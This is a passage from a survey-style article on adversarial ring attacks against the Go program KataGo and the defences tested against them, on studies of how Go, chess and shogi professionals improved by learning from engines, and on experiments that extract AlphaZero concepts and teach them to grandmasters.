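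Wang and colleagues then barred KataGo from passing while it still had useful moves, which stopped this attack completely. They trained another attacker against the modified program, using about 14% of KataGo's training compute. It found a much more serious weakness, which also worked against the unmodified KataGo:

| Positions KataGo searched per move | Attacker's wins | Games |
|---|---|---|
| None, network only | 100% | 1,000 |
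| 4,096 | 97.3% | 1,000 |
| 1 million | 82% | 50 |
| 10 million | 72% | 50 |

The same researchers estimate that KataGo is already superhuman when it searches about 128 positions per move. Searching ten million positions takes more than an hour per move on high-end consumer hardware.

The attacker was still a poor Go player. A novice on the research team beat it, and in more than 2,300 public games on the KGS server it ranked at about 17 kyu, a beginner's level. It was at some disadvantage in those games because it searched as if its human opponents were KataGo. So a beginner can beat the attacker, the attacker beats KataGo, and KataGo beats professionals. Czarnecki and colleagues had suggested in their spinning-top hypothesis that such cycles would become rare near the best play. The rating estimate for KataGo also relied on the assumption that they were unimportant.

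### How the attack on encircled groups works

In a typical game, the attacker places a small group of stones in one part of the board and lets KataGo surround it with stones that join into a ring. The attacker then slowly encircles the ring from outside, often while playing elsewhere, and fills its liberties until it can capture the whole ring.

Wang and colleagues describe one such game. KataGo's estimated chance of winning passed 90% before move 10. The attacker set up the inner group at move 20 and began the outer encirclement at move 74. KataGo could have saved its ring with a simple move at any time until move 189, and even a player with a few months' experience might have found it. In games like this, KataGo usually estimates its chance of winning at more than 99% until shortly before the capture, sometimes until one move before.

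Wu, KataGo's developer, suggested that the network miscounts the ring's liberties. It may add them up by passing information from stone to stone, without detecting when it has come back to where it started. A ring with four liberties would then be counted as having eight or twelve, and look safe. Wang and colleagues found some support for this by changing the colour of a single stone in a position from a real game. The change broke the ring but altered the score by at most one point and left the best moves the same. Many versions of KataGo nevertheless evaluated the two positions very differently. This shows that the ring itself causes the error, but not that miscounting is the reason.

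More search helps KataGo only when the capture is few enough moves away. Wang and colleagues examined ten positions where KataGo had made a losing move after searching 1,600 positions. After searching 500,000, it found a winning move in eight of them. They also tested five positions from games that KataGo had lost while searching a million positions per move, and it still chose a losing move in all five after searching a billion. Attackers trained against deeper searches set up captures that take more moves to complete.

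### A person learns the attack

Kellin Pelrine, a strong Go player on the research team, studied the attacker's games and learned to use the method without a computer's help. He won 14 of 15 games against the strongest bot then available on KGS, a version of KataGo that someone else had set up. He also beat it after giving it nine free stones at the start, a handicap with which a human professional would almost never lose. Engadget's *Human convincingly beats AI at Go with help from a bot* quotes him as saying the method is "not completely trivial but it's not super-difficult" to learn.

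Other Go programs shared KataGo's weakness. Pelrine beat Leela Zero when it searched 100,000 positions per move, and other people used the method against ELF OpenGo, Sai and Tencent's FineArt. The attacking program, which had not trained against Leela Zero or ELF, won only 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF. In a comment on *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes*, an experienced Go player said the figures were low because the attacker had memorised particular ways of setting up a ring against KataGo. The programs choose different moves before the final positions, but all badly misjudge those same positions.

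Wang and colleagues also report that a group led by Timbers attacked a private copy of AlphaZero and won 65% of games when the copy ran 800 simulations per move. Wang's group estimates that the copy's strength was between that of a top-300 human player and slightly superhuman.

### Three defences

Wu began adding ring positions to KataGo's training in December 2022. By May 2023, the original attacker won none of 400 games against the new version when KataGo used search. But Wang and colleagues trained the attacker further, and it won again with slightly different rings.

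Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested later versions of this defence and two others. For one, they alternated between training an attacker and training KataGo to resist it, for nine rounds. For the other, they replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, which can relate distant parts of the board to each other directly. The table gives the attackers' win rates, with the number of positions the defending program searched per move:

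| Defending program | Earlier attacker | New attacker, 4,096 positions | New attacker, deeper search |
|---|---|---|---|
| KataGo, May 2023 | 0% | 47% | 17.5% (100,000) |
| KataGo, December 2023 | 0% | 65% | 27% (65,536) |
| KataGo, May 2024 | 3% | 75% | 56% (65,536) |
| KataGo after nine rounds | About 3% | 59% | 42% (65,536) |
| Vision transformer | 2.5% | – | 78% (65,536) |

Each defence worked well against attacks the program had already faced, but much less well against new ones. Adapting an older attacker to the May 2024 KataGo took 293 GPU-days, less than 1% of the computation used to train that network. The new attacks still used rings, but the rings differed in size, location or the stones inside them. People found all these attacks about equally easy to defend against.

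The nine rounds gave partial protection. Tseng and colleagues trained a separate attacker, starting from a version that had not yet learned to use rings. It won 81% of games when the defender searched 512 positions but only 4% at 4,096. Finding attacks took 18 times as much computation as learning to stop them, which limited how many the defender could train on. The defence also seems to have weakened KataGo's general play, since the original won 66% of its games against the defended version at 4,096 positions.

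One attacker that didn't use a ring beat the December 2023 KataGo in 91% of games, at 512 positions per move, by getting it to give away two stones. KataGo played as if it could capture one stone in return, but the rule against repeating an earlier board position made that capture illegal. It made this mistake even though its network received an input marking the moves this rule forbids. After Wu added positions from this attack to KataGo's training, the attacker won none of 200 games.

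Tseng and colleagues propose a standard called human robustness, which a program meets if it never makes a game-losing mistake that a person of ordinary skill would consistently avoid. None of their defended programs met it, although with enough search all of them were at least about as strong as top professionals.

The newest KataGo in these tests dates from May 2024, the month its developers began releasing larger networks, so the win rates may not apply to the program Shin played in 2026. But *A Study of Solving Life-and-Death Problems in Go Using Relevance-Zone Based Solvers* (2025) still listed these attacks, along with ladders, among the imperfections of programs trained like AlphaZero. The notes for KataGo's May 2026 release, *Bunch of bugfixes yay, and better Metal for MacOS*, announced experimental support for training transformers, but Tseng and colleagues' result gives little reason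 to expect this change alone to solve the problem.

### Positions that people added to training

KataGo was already learning from positions chosen by people before anyone attacked it. Some corner openings, especially variations of the Flying Dagger, are extremely complicated and require unusual moves to avoid falling behind. Self-play had not taught KataGo to handle them reliably, so its developers added a large collection of these variations to its training. According to Wang and colleagues, this solved the problem for KataGo, while other programs still played some of the variations badly.

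To teach the network about the rings, Wu spent several hours making sets of similar positions by hand. For example, the same group might appear with different numbers of liberties, so that the network had to learn which differences mattered. At first, 0.08% of training games started from these positions, and the share grew to a few tenths of a percent as online players sent in more examples.

People chose the positions for KataGo to practise, but KataGo played on from each one against itself and learned from its own search and the game's result. This differs from training on human demonstrations, in which people also supply the moves.

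Two of the automatic methods listed in *Regret-Guided Search Control for Efficient Learning in AlphaZero* also supply starting positions. KataGo modifies positions from its past games, and Go-Exploit restarts from positions that came up in earlier games or searches. Go-Exploit learned more efficiently than AlphaZero in Connect Four and on a small Go board. But both methods start from positions the program already reaches or considers, so they may still rarely produce a situation as unusual as an encircled ring.

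People can also help during analysis. An experimental KataGo feature from October 2025 lets a user play through a variation until the program finds a move it had missed. When the user returns to an earlier position, KataGo is much more likely to consider that move.

### Would human games have closed the gap?

Human games probably would not have taught KataGo to handle rings. Rings are very uncommon in normal play, and a notable one comes up in top professional games only once every few years, so a network that imitated those games would have had few examples to learn from. People defend against the attack easily because they can count liberties in shapes they have never seen, a skill that a network does not necessarily learn from game records.

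The nine-round experiment is stronger evidence. About 18% of the defender's games were against an attacker that used rings, far more than any collection of human games would contain, and attackers still beat it with new rings. Adding examples worked better for the corner openings, perhaps because the same sequences of moves recur there, while a ring can take many shapes.

Few tests of programs trained on human games are available. In *Bridging Local and Global Knowledge via Transformer in Board Games* (2024), Tseng and colleagues describe a network, part convolutional and part transformer, that learned from games by both programs and people. It resisted ring positions better than an ordinary convolutional network but was still vulnerable. Including human games therefore did not remove the weakness, but the mixed training data makes it impossible to tell whether they reduced it. Since 2024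 KataGo has also included a network that imitates human players, and testing it on the same positions would give a clearer answer.

The vision transformer also failed, so convolution is unlikely to be the only cause, but that program had learned by self-play too. Tseng and colleagues consider self-play a likely cause, because an opponent with the same blind spot never exploits the mistake. They also say the problem could lie in deep learning more generally. Self-play explains well why KataGo had so little practice with rings before 2022, but it explains less well why the program still failed on slightly different rings after plenty of practice. A league of varied opponents like AlphaStar's, or the method DeepNash used for Stratego, might find such weaknesses during training, but Tseng and colleagues left both for future work.

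## Observational studies of professionals who learn from engines

Despite these blind spots, professional Go players study with KataGo and similar programs every day. The rules forbid them to use an engine during a match, so any improvement in their moves must come from what they learned beforehand. Researchers have looked for such improvement in archives that record every move of many thousands of professional games.

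### Move quality since 1950

*Superhuman Artificial Intelligence Can Improve Human Decision Making by Increasing Novelty* (Shin, Kim and colleagues, 2023) examined 5.8 million moves that professionals played between 1950 and 2021, using only the first 60 moves of each game. For every move, KataGo chose its own move in the same position and estimated the chance of winning after each of the two. The professional's move scored 100 minus the difference in percentage points. For example, if KataGo gave its own move a 55% chance and the professional's move 52%, the score was 97. KataGo simulated 10,000 continuations per move to make these estimates, or 58 billion in total.

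To measure novelty, the researchers found the first move in each game that produced a sequence not seen in any earlier game. They subtracted that move's number from 60. A game that leaves the known sequences at move 10 scores 50, and one that leaves them at move 25 scores 35.

The quality of professional Go players' moves improved very little from 1950 to 2016, then rose sharply after AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol and strong programs reached the public in 2017. The novelty of their moves also rose sharply after 2016. It had been falling for decades, because players take longer to leave known sequences as the archive of games grows. The analysis tracked changes within each player's career, so the arrival of a better generation of players can't be the whole explanation.

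Before the engines arrived, the first move in each game to depart from known sequences scored 0.61 points below other moves. Afterward, these new moves improved by 1.11 points and other moves by 0.60, which narrowed the gap to 0.09 points.

Shin and colleagues suggest that engines encouraged players to try new ideas, which in turn improved their decisions. They may be right, but the data support this only weakly. Only one of the 60 moves in each game is the first new move, so the extra gain on those moves adds about 0.01 points to an average improvement of about 0.6. However, this calculation leaves out any benefit on later moves, all of which players also made in unfamiliar positions.

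### Learning or memorising

Shin and colleagues tested whether professionals had improved only by memorising what engines play. About 40% of moves matched KataGo's choice, and the improvement remained when the researchers left these out. Players also chose better moves between moves 21 and 50, although 99% of games had reached a new sequence by move 21. They improved too in their first reply after an opponent departed from KataGo's choices, when a memorised line would have run out. The researchers also added 600,000 moves from engine games to the archive and dated them just before the engines appeared. Novelty still rose, which suggests that players weren't just copying new moves from such games.

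These tests make it very unlikely that players only recite whole openings, but they are weaker evidence against memorising parts of a game. If a professional plays a memorised new engine sequence in one corner, the position will still count as new when the other three corners differ from any earlier game. The 600,000 engine moves also amount to only about 10,000 openings of 60 moves, probably far fewer than professionals had collectively studied by 2021.

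### After the release of Leela

DeepMind never released AlphaGo, so most players couldn't study with a superhuman program until February 2017, when the free program Leela adopted similar methods in an update. *How Does Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?* (Choi, Kang and colleagues, 2023) compares professional play before and after that date. It uses Leela's successor, Leela Zero, to evaluate the first 30 moves in each of 24,973 professional games from 2015 to 2019, a total of 749,190 moves.

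Before the release, the average move lowered the player's chance of winning by 2.47 percentage points compared with Leela Zero's choice. Afterwards, the average loss was 0.76 points smaller. Over the 15 moves each player makes in such an opening, the total loss fell from about 37 points to 26. The improvement was about 0.2 points in the first full quarter after the release, then grew by roughly 0.12 points per quarter and reached 1.3 points by the end of 2019. This gradual improvement is consistent with players learning a new way to play.

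Players also made fewer and smaller mistakes. Choi and colleagues counted a move as an error if it left the player's winning chance at least 10 percentage points lower than after their previous move. Errors fell by 34%, from about one per player in every six openings to one in every nine. A player's largest single drop in winning chance during the opening shrank by 22%, to about five points.

Players under 27 improved by 0.20 to 0.27 points more than older players, and they became more likely to choose the move that Leela Zero ranked first. Weaker professionals improved slightly more than the best ones. Players in China and South Korea improved more than those in Japan, where Choi and colleagues think players had less exposure to the new programs. One of their indicators of exposure is Google searches for AlphaGo, which is a doubtful measure of interest in China because the country blocks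 Google. However, DeepMind held AlphaGo's public matches in South Korea and China, and none in Japan.

The improvement was also concentrated early in the game. Younger players' extra gain averaged 0.203 points per move over the first 30 moves but only 0.050 over the first 180, so about two-thirds of the total came in the first 30 moves. Choi and colleagues attribute this to the greater uncertainty of the opening, where players used to rely on rules of thumb. Preparation could explain it equally well, since openings are the easiest part of the game to study at home.

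### Did the engines cause the improvement?

Everyone could download Leela, so there was no untreated group. Choi and colleagues acknowledge this and use older players as a partial substitute. If older players learned from engines too, comparing them with younger players understates the effect. The comparison also assumes that both groups would otherwise have improved at the same rate. They did in 2015 and 2016, but two years is a short time to establish a trend.

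*Computers and chess masters* (Bilalić, Graf and Vaci, 2024) describes an earlier study by Shin's group that came closer to having an untreated group. Go players in the Korean army had no access to the new engines and did not improve significantly, while players with access did. But the soldiers probably also had less time to practise and fewer strong opponents, which could have held them back even with the same engines.

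Better online training is a less convincing explanation for the sudden change. Players had been meeting on Go servers since the early 1990s, and Shin and colleagues found almost no improvement in the following two decades. The pandemic later moved many tournaments online, which may have affected the last two years of their data, but the data used by Choi and colleagues end in 2019. Choi and colleagues also found no improvement after the 2015 release of Crazy Stone, a Go program much weaker than professionals, so having another computer to practise with was apparently not enough.

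Another problem is that Choi and colleagues scored professionals' moves with Leela Zero, the same engine the professionals had studied with. A player who copied the moves it favors would score higher even if some of those moves made no difference to the result of the game. Shin and colleagues used KataGo, which is a partial check, but KataGo also learned by self-play and may favor some of the same moves. KataGo's tendency to misjudge encircled groups should matter little in the first 60 moves.

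Results between professionals can't show whether they improved overall, because every game has one winner and one loser however much both players improve. They can show whether one group gained on another. Younger players won 53.1% of their games against older ones before the release and 58.5% afterwards. After adjusting for other differences, their chance of winning rose by 2.4 percentage points, and better opening moves accounted for about a fifth of that. This is a much smaller effect than the engine's estimates might suggest, because a two-point advantage matters a lot between programs that hardly ever waste it, but people often make larger mistakes later in the game.

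*AI Teaches Humans to Handle Complexity in the Game of Go* (Cerioli, Servedio and colleagues, 2026) provides evidence that part of the change in playing style began before AlphaGo. The researchers measured "strategic tension," which is high when a single move can affect many unsettled parts of the board. To calculate it, they had KataGo predict who would own each point, added a stone at a random place, and recorded how the predictions changed. They repeated this many times to find which groups and contested areas depended on each other. Tension is the largest eigenvalue of the resulting table of connections, which is larger when a disturbance in one area can spread through many others.

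In professional games from 1980 to 2026, tension was fairly stable until 2007, rose after 2008, and peaked between 2016 and 2019. It then settled above the level of earlier decades. Players' general improvement is unlikely to explain the rise, because among amateurs tension falls as players get stronger. Cerioli and colleagues connect the early rise to the first programs that used Monte Carlo tree search. But those programs were still weaker than professionals, and Choi and colleagues found that even the 2015 version of Crazy Stone had no effect on opening quality. The early rise probably had other causes, which may have continued after 2016.

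Engines are still the most plausible main cause of the sudden improvement in openings. The timing fits, players began choosing the engines' moves more often, and the available evidence suggests that players with less exposure to engines improved less. But the 0.76-point improvement that Choi and colleagues measured may be partly due to other influences, and nobody has converted it into a gain in human playing strength.

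### Chess players had strong engines much earlier

Chess in the 1970s and 1980s provides a better comparison group, because Western European players could buy chess computers from 1977, while Soviet players had to wait until about 1989. *Training with AI* (Gaessler and Piezunka, 2023) used data on more than 20,000 players and 500,000 tournament games. It found that players with access improved more during that time, especially those who were relatively weak or had few people to train with.

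These early computers were weaker than the best players and mainly replaced missing training partners. They were imperfect substitutes because they did not make typically human mistakes, so players could not practice exploiting such mistakes against them. Western and Soviet chess also differed in many other ways. For example, the Soviet Union had an outstanding training system, so its players may have had less room to improve.

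By the time AlphaZero appeared, top chess players had been using engines stronger than themselves for well over a decade. Bilalić and colleagues examined 11.6 million decisions by elite players, covering the world's top 20 from 1985 to 2021, and compared their moves with an engine's. Accuracy improved fairly steadily over the whole period. The youngest top players made a marked gain in the late 1990s, when powerful home computers and the internet became common. The abstract reports no significant effect from neural-network engines on the best players so far. (The introduction claims a marked improvement in the late 2010s as well, which contradicts the abstract.)

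The contrast with Go makes sense because in little more than a year, Go professionals went from programs that were no match for them to programs they couldn't beat, while chess players already had superhuman engines and only got stronger ones. The chess data also end soon after the new engines arrived. DeepMind published ten of AlphaZero's games in December 2017 and about 200 more a year later, and Stockfish did not adopt a neural network until 2020.

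Neural engines may have changed the style of top chess more than its accuracy. In June 2019 the world champion Magnus Carlsen called AlphaZero his hero and said it had made him a very different player in style. *Chess as a Testing Grounds for the Oracle Approach to AI Safety* (2020) mentions anecdotal reports that top players were pushing the pawn in front of the king's rook more often. *Diversifying AI* (2023) cites research from 2022 that found that professionals' style changed after AlphaZero's games against Stockfish.

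### Shogi and Sota Fujii's generation

Akira Watanabe, who has held several of shogi's major titles, once predicted that engines would not beat professionals, but he later used them actively. He said that a new standard move used to take around ten years to establish and now takes a day. Since every player can use the same engines, he expected differences in skill to shrink.

Yamamura and Hayashi (2024), in *AI, ageing and brain-work productivity*, looked for such effects in 88,788 professional games from 1968 to 2019. They estimated how much a player's chance of winning fell with each year of age and with each year of delay in turning professional, after adjusting for both players' ratings. They treated an early debut as a sign of innate ability.

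| Period | Typical study aids | Loss per year of age | Loss per year of later debut |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1968–1989 | Books and printed games | 0.4 points | 0.5 points |
| 1990–2012 | Databases and the internet | 0.6 points | 0.4 points |
| 2013–2019 | Engines | 0.7 points | 0.05 points |

Yamamura and Hayashi conclude that engines reduced the importance of innate ability and made players decline faster with age. The evidence on age is weak. The increase from 0.6 to 0.7 points is within the margin of error, while the earlier increase from 0.4 to 0.6 is more than three standard errors. The decline therefore accelerated mainly when databases and the internet arrived. (The paper's text gives a loss of about 2.2 points per year for the last period, which does not match its own table.)

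The debut effect almost disappeared in the last period, which fits Watanabe's comment, though this estimate is also uncertain. Debut age is a crude measure of innate ability because it also reflects when a child started playing and who taught them. Including ratings makes the result even harder to interpret, since a rating already captures most of the effect of age and ability.

The best-known player of the engine era is Sota Fujii, who turned professional in 2016 at the age of 14 and won his first 29 official games. In October 2023 he became the first player to hold all eight major shogi titles at once. Fujii studies with engines on powerful computers, but he only started using them around the time he turned professional. At 12 he had already won a national championship for solving checkmate problems, competing against professionals. People often describe him as a product of engine training.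 Engines probably helped him improve, but we can't tell from his record how good he would have been without them. His dominance also doesn't fit easily with the idea that engines make players more equal.

### Openings and preparation

Players often complain that everyone now copies the same engine openings. Beheim (2025) tested part of this claim in *Opening strategies in the game of go from feudalism to superhuman AI*, using 118,348 games between people from 1600 to 2024. He measured the variety of the first two moves as an "effective number" of openings, which is four if players use four openings equally often but about 1.2 if they use one of them 97% of the time and the others 1% each.

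By this measure, variety in Go reached its lowest point in 2012, four years before AlphaGo beat Lee Sedol, and rose moderately when the engines arrived. Openings changed unusually fast in 2018, then returned to their earlier pace of change. Beheim connects the long decline in variety to many small communities of players merging into a few large ones. Players also had little reason to abandon their first moves after the engines arrived, because the engines had learned many of the same moves through self-play.

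The complaint has more support deeper into the opening. Beheim found, for instance, that when both players start on the 4-4 points in neighbouring corners, there were fewer common continuations after 2016 than in the preceding internet era. Cerioli and colleagues also cite a 2025 study by Choi's group that found professionals converging on fewer patterns. These findings are compatible with the rise in novelty that Shin and colleagues measured, because players can leave the old sequences earlier while many of them adopt similar new ideas.

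Engines also make preparation more important, because a player who has studied a position can play the engine's moves from memory. Modern Go professionals make almost no errors that lose three points or more in the first 40 moves of balanced games, according to Cerioli and colleagues. They make such errors on about 5–10% of moves between moves 80 and 150, and on nearly 15% towards move 190. Preparation is a likely reason for the accurate openings, but harder positions, tiredness and time pressure probably contribute to the later errors. In chess, some organisers have responded by shuffling the pieces on the back rank before each game, which makes memorised openings useless. A professional tour with this format began in 2025.

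### Cheating and the work of professionals

Engines are so much stronger than people that even a few looks at one during a game could help a player. A young Chinese professional used an engine on a phone in the national Go championship of December 2024, and the Chinese Go association banned her for eight years. Suspicion of cheating can also harm players. In October 2016 the Japan Shogi Association suspended Hiroyuki Miura just before he was due to challenge Watanabe for a major title, because other players suspected him of using an engine. An independent committee found no evidence of cheating, but Miura had already lost his place in the match.

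Lee Sedol retired in November 2019, aged 36. He said that even if he became the best player, there would still be an opponent nobody could defeat. He had also been in a long dispute with the Korean Go association, so AI may not have been his only reason. Lee has since designed board games, and in 2025 he took a teaching post at a South Korean science university.

Other top players continued to earn a good living, and professionals still attract sponsors even though a free program can beat all of them. Choi and colleagues report prize earnings for 2020 of about $920,000 for Shin Jinseo and almost $1.2 million for Yuta Iyama of Japan. Iyama earned more although Shin was the top-ranked player, which shows how much income depends on sponsors. A newspaper company, for example, funds Japan's Kisei tournament, which has a first prize of about $413,000. In shogi, Fujii earned a record of about 186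 million yen in prize money and game fees in 2023, beating the 166 million that Yoshiharu Habu earned in 1995.

Engines have taken over some of the work that players used to do for each other. Professionals traditionally replayed a game together afterwards and discussed where it went wrong. Shin Jinseo said that this had become "almost meaningless", because an engine shows immediately how much each move worsened the player's position. Broadcasts of Go, shogi and chess now often display an engine's evaluation, so viewers can see that a move was a mistake before the commentator speaks. Commentators and teachers still have to explain why it was a mistake, because the engine shows only a percentage. None of these studies measured income from teaching or commentary, and the prize figures cover only a few stars, so it is unclear how ordinary professionals have fared.

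## Experiments that teach engine ideas to strong players

Records of professional games show that players improved after the engines arrived, but not how much of the improvement came from understanding and how much from memory. An experiment can better separate the two by teaching players an idea with a few positions and then testing them on positions they have never seen. Researchers at DeepMind tried this with four chess grandmasters, using ideas from AlphaZero. They first had to find the ideas in AlphaZero's network, which doesn't express them in words. Earlier work had shown that the network contains many ideas people already know.

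### Human concepts inside AlphaZero's network

When AlphaZero's network evaluates a position, it turns the board into a long list of numbers called activations, which its 20 blocks of layers revise in turn. In *Acquisition of chess knowledge in AlphaZero*, McGrath, Kapishnikov and colleagues (2022) used linear probes to look for human concepts in these numbers. A linear probe is a formula that multiplies each activation by a weight and adds up the results. To test for the bishop pair, for example, the researchers labeled each position 1 if the player to move had both bishops and 0 if not, then chose the weights that best predicted the label, leaving the network unchanged. If the probe also works on new positions, the activations contain that information in a form that a weighted sum can extract.

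Most of the labels came from the hand-written evaluation in Stockfish 8 and from 116 concepts that the researchers programmed themselves. The positions came from 100,000 human games, although AlphaZero had never trained on human games.

A probe can also succeed because a concept is easy to calculate from the board. McGrath and colleagues therefore ran the same probes on the raw board and on an untrained network. For many concepts, these probes predicted poorly while those on the trained network predicted well, so AlphaZero must have learned to compute these concepts. Probe accuracy in the trained network usually rose over the first ten blocks and then levelled off. But the probe for whether the opponent threatens checkmate in one move kept improving through the later blocks, which suggests that the network looks at least one move ahead even without search.

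Probes show only correlation, so AlphaZero might contain information without using it to choose moves. To test this, the researchers tried to predict the network's value estimates from human concepts. When they used only the difference in the number of each type of piece, the best-fitting weights were close to the standard piece values. But Stockfish's "imbalance" term had almost no weight in predicting the estimates, even though probes could find it in the early layers.

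Much of the network also remains unexplained. An automatic search for recurring patterns in the later layers found mostly ones that the researchers couldn't interpret. *Exploring Human-AI Conceptual Alignment through the Prism of Chess* (Lomasov, Goldfeder and colleagues, 2025) found something similar in a different grandmaster-level network, a transformer. Its early layers encoded concepts such as control of the centre with up to 85% accuracy, but accuracy fell to 50–65% in the deeper layers.

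### The order in which AlphaZero learned

McGrath and colleagues repeated their tests on versions of the network saved during a million training steps:

| Training steps | Change in the network |
|---|---|
| 2,000 | Material and space begin to affect its value estimates |
| After 8,000 | King safety, threats and mobility begin to have an effect |
| 25,000–60,000 | It adopts the standard opening moves |
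| About 32,000 | Probes for many concepts start to become much more accurate |
| 128,000 | Its piece values are close to the usual human ones |

Vladimir Kramnik, a former world champion and a co-author, studied games between these versions before seeing the other results. The version from step 32,000 won all 100 games against the one from step 16,000, which Kramnik attributed to a better grasp of material. He thought the next two versions improved mainly in king safety and in judging which attacks would succeed. His account matches the measurements well, which makes it more likely that the probes found something that affects play.

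AlphaZero began training with all 20 first moves about equally likely and gradually narrowed its choice, whereas people before 1800 nearly always opened by moving the king's pawn two squares and only later tried alternatives. Separate training runs also produced different preferences. In the Ruy Lopez, an opening in which experts consider two of Black's replies equally good, two runs put about 90% of their probability on one reply and two runs put nearly as much on the other. A strong preference in one network may therefore be arbitrary, so anyone who wants to learn from AlphaZero has to distinguish such preferences from real discoveries.

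### Searching for ideas that people lack

In *Bridging the Human–AI Knowledge Gap* (2023), Schut, Tomašev and colleagues looked for concepts that AlphaZero uses and human players don't. They couldn't use probes, which need labels, because people can't label a concept they don't know. They published the final version in 2025 as *Bridging the human–AI knowledge gap through concept discovery and transfer in AlphaZero*.

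The researchers started with positions where two late versions of AlphaZero, 75 Elo points apart, preferred different moves. The stronger version had presumably learned something there that the weaker one had not. For each position they compared the line of play AlphaZero's search preferred with lines it had rejected, and left out pairs that it valued almost equally. They then looked for a list of weights v that gives the preferred line a higher total at every move t:

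v · z⁺ₜ > v · z⁻ₜ

Here z⁺ₜ stands for the activations in the preferred line and z⁻ₜ for those in the rejected one. Suppose there are only three activations, with values of 0.9, 0.2 and 0.4 in the preferred line and 0.3, 0.2 and 0.7 in the rejected line. The weights 1, 0 and 0 give totals of 0.9 and 0.3, so they meet the condition. Many other sets of weights would too, and the method picks the one with the smallest total size, which leaves most weights at zero. For plans that work by preventing something, the inequality is reversed. Schut and colleagues call the resulting list of weights a concept. It has no name or description, but they can find other positions that fit it and use them as examples.

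Many of these candidates were familiar ideas or applied to just one position, so the researchers filtered them twice. They first tested whether a concept could be taught to another network. The student was an early version of AlphaZero that chose the same move as the final version in fewer than 20% of the concept's positions. It trained on some of those positions and was tested on the rest. Students trained this way improved more than students trained on random positions from AlphaZero's games. They also improved more when tested on random positions, so part of what they learned was probably general chess skill. This stage removed 97.6% of the candidates.

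The second filter tested for novelty. The researchers ran positions from AlphaZero's games and from grandmasters' games through the network and extracted the basic patterns in each set of activations. They kept a concept only if AlphaZero's patterns could always reconstruct it better than the grandmasters' patterns could. This removed another 27.1%, so fewer than 20 of every 1,000 original candidates passed both filters.

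The novelty filter tests what people know only indirectly, because it covers positions from grandmasters' games, and a player may understand an idea that rarely comes up in play. The difference between the two sets of games was also modest, with AlphaZero's containing about 5% more independent patterns than the human games in one of the two layers searched.

### Four grandmasters, before and after

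The four participants were current or former world champions. Each worked on three or four concepts, with four puzzles per concept in each test. They first tried to find the best move in one set of puzzles. They then studied AlphaZero's solutions to those puzzles, shown as sequences of moves without explanation. Finally, they attempted a new set based on the same concepts. Nobody told them which puzzles belonged together, and study time was limited. A puzzle counted as solved if the answer matched AlphaZero's solution.

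| Grandmaster | Solved before studying | Solved afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 2 | 4 of 12 | 7 of 12 |
| 3 | 3 of 12 | 5 of 12 |
| 4 | 6 of 16 | 7 of 15 |
| Total | 13 of 52 (25%) | 24 of 51 (47%) |

In one puzzle, the grandmaster developed a bishop to a natural square near the centre. AlphaZero first put the bishop two squares further along the same diagonal, inviting Black to drive it back with a pawn, and then retreated it to the grandmaster's square. The detour takes an extra move, but the pawn's advance weakens the shelter around Black's king. A few moves later, White can give up the queen for a knight and a bishop and have the better position, whereas the same sacrifice would lose if the pawn had not advanced.

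A second puzzle for the same concept begins with a quiet queen move that prepares a pawn sacrifice in front of White's own king. Schut and colleagues admit it isn't clear what the two positions have in common. The grandmaster who studied this concept solved none of four puzzles beforehand and two of four afterward, and called the idea behind the second puzzle useful but "not natural".

### Learning, luck or practice

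All four players improved, but chance could explain most of their individual gains. If a player has a 40% chance of solving any puzzle, their scores on two sets of 12 will typically differ by about 2.4 puzzles by chance alone. Only the first player's gain of five is clearly larger than that. The researchers assigned puzzles to the two tests at random, which prevents deliberate bias, but sets this small may still differ in difficulty.

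The combined result is stronger. Across the 13 concepts, scores rose for eight, stayed the same for three and fell for two, with an average gain of 0.85 puzzles per concept. Schut and colleagues give a standard error of 0.12, but this can't be right if it describes the variation between concepts. With eight gains and two losses that add up to 11 puzzles, it must be at least 0.32. The average gain is then at most 2.7 standard errors, which is still probably more than luck but much less certain than the published figure implies. (The paper also gives the fourth player's gain as 6%, which would fit a final score of 7 out of 16. With 15 puzzles, it is about nine percentage points.)

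Even a real gain might not come from the concepts. By the second test, the players had seen a dozen or more solutions in which the natural move was wrong, so they may have started looking for stranger moves. Schut and colleagues mention this possibility but argue that such experienced players already search for unusual ideas. Even if they do, knowing what kind of answer scores well on a particular test would still help them. A control group could have studied random AlphaZero positions before taking the same second test. The researchers used this comparison for their student networks, but not for the grandmasters, whose time was scarce. They describe the result as a proof of concept.

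The puzzles also tested agreement with AlphaZero. Players who agree with it more often in positions chosen for this purpose may not win more games, and the researchers didn't test whether the gain lasted. Still, the experiment gives modest evidence, which records of professional play can't, that the best players can pick up something general from an engine's moves without an explanation. The final puzzles were new to the players and had fixed answers, so memorising the earlier solutions would not have been enough.

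No one knows how much more the players could learn. The researchers chose concepts that could be taught to a network, so the scores don't represent everything AlphaZero has learned. They also considered only concepts that a simple weighted sum can capture, and others might be harder to teach.

### Club players with an engine at hand

Larger studies have used weaker players and more ordinary ideas. *Currently reading Poulidis et al. (2025) on how Self-Regulated AI Use Hinders* (Glessmer, 2026) describes a randomised trial by Stefanos Poulidis, Hamsa Bastani and Osbert Bastani with 216 chess club members, about half of them aged 18 or under. The players trained at home for 12 weeks against an engine set to their level. Everyone received automatic tips in critical positions, and one group could also ask for help, including the best move, at any time.

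According to Knowledge at Wharton's *When does AI assistance undermine learning*, players who received only automatic tips improved by 64%, while those who could also ask for more help improved by 30%. The second group used the extra help sparingly at first, but by the end they were asking for the best move every three or four moves. Strong players overused it too. The difference between the groups remained weeks later.

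Because the trial assigned people to groups at random, it is much better evidence of cause and effect than the grandmaster study. But both groups got tips from an engine, so the trial can't show how either group compares with people who train in the ordinary way. It mainly found that people can learn much less from the same engine if they are able to skip the thinking.

The timing of feedback may matter as well. Riedl and Bogert, in *Effects of AI Feedback on Learning, the Skill Gap, and Intellectual Diversity*, followed 52,000 players on a large online chess platform who could ask an engine to analyse their games. The engine was Stockfish, which rated every move and showed better alternatives, according to *Who Benefits from AI* (2024), another version of the study. Players mostly asked for analysis after doing well, but their play got worse after they analysed successes and improved after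 they analysed failures. Because players chose which games to analyse, some of the difference may come from the kind of player who reviews losses.

### Explanations and advice people can follow

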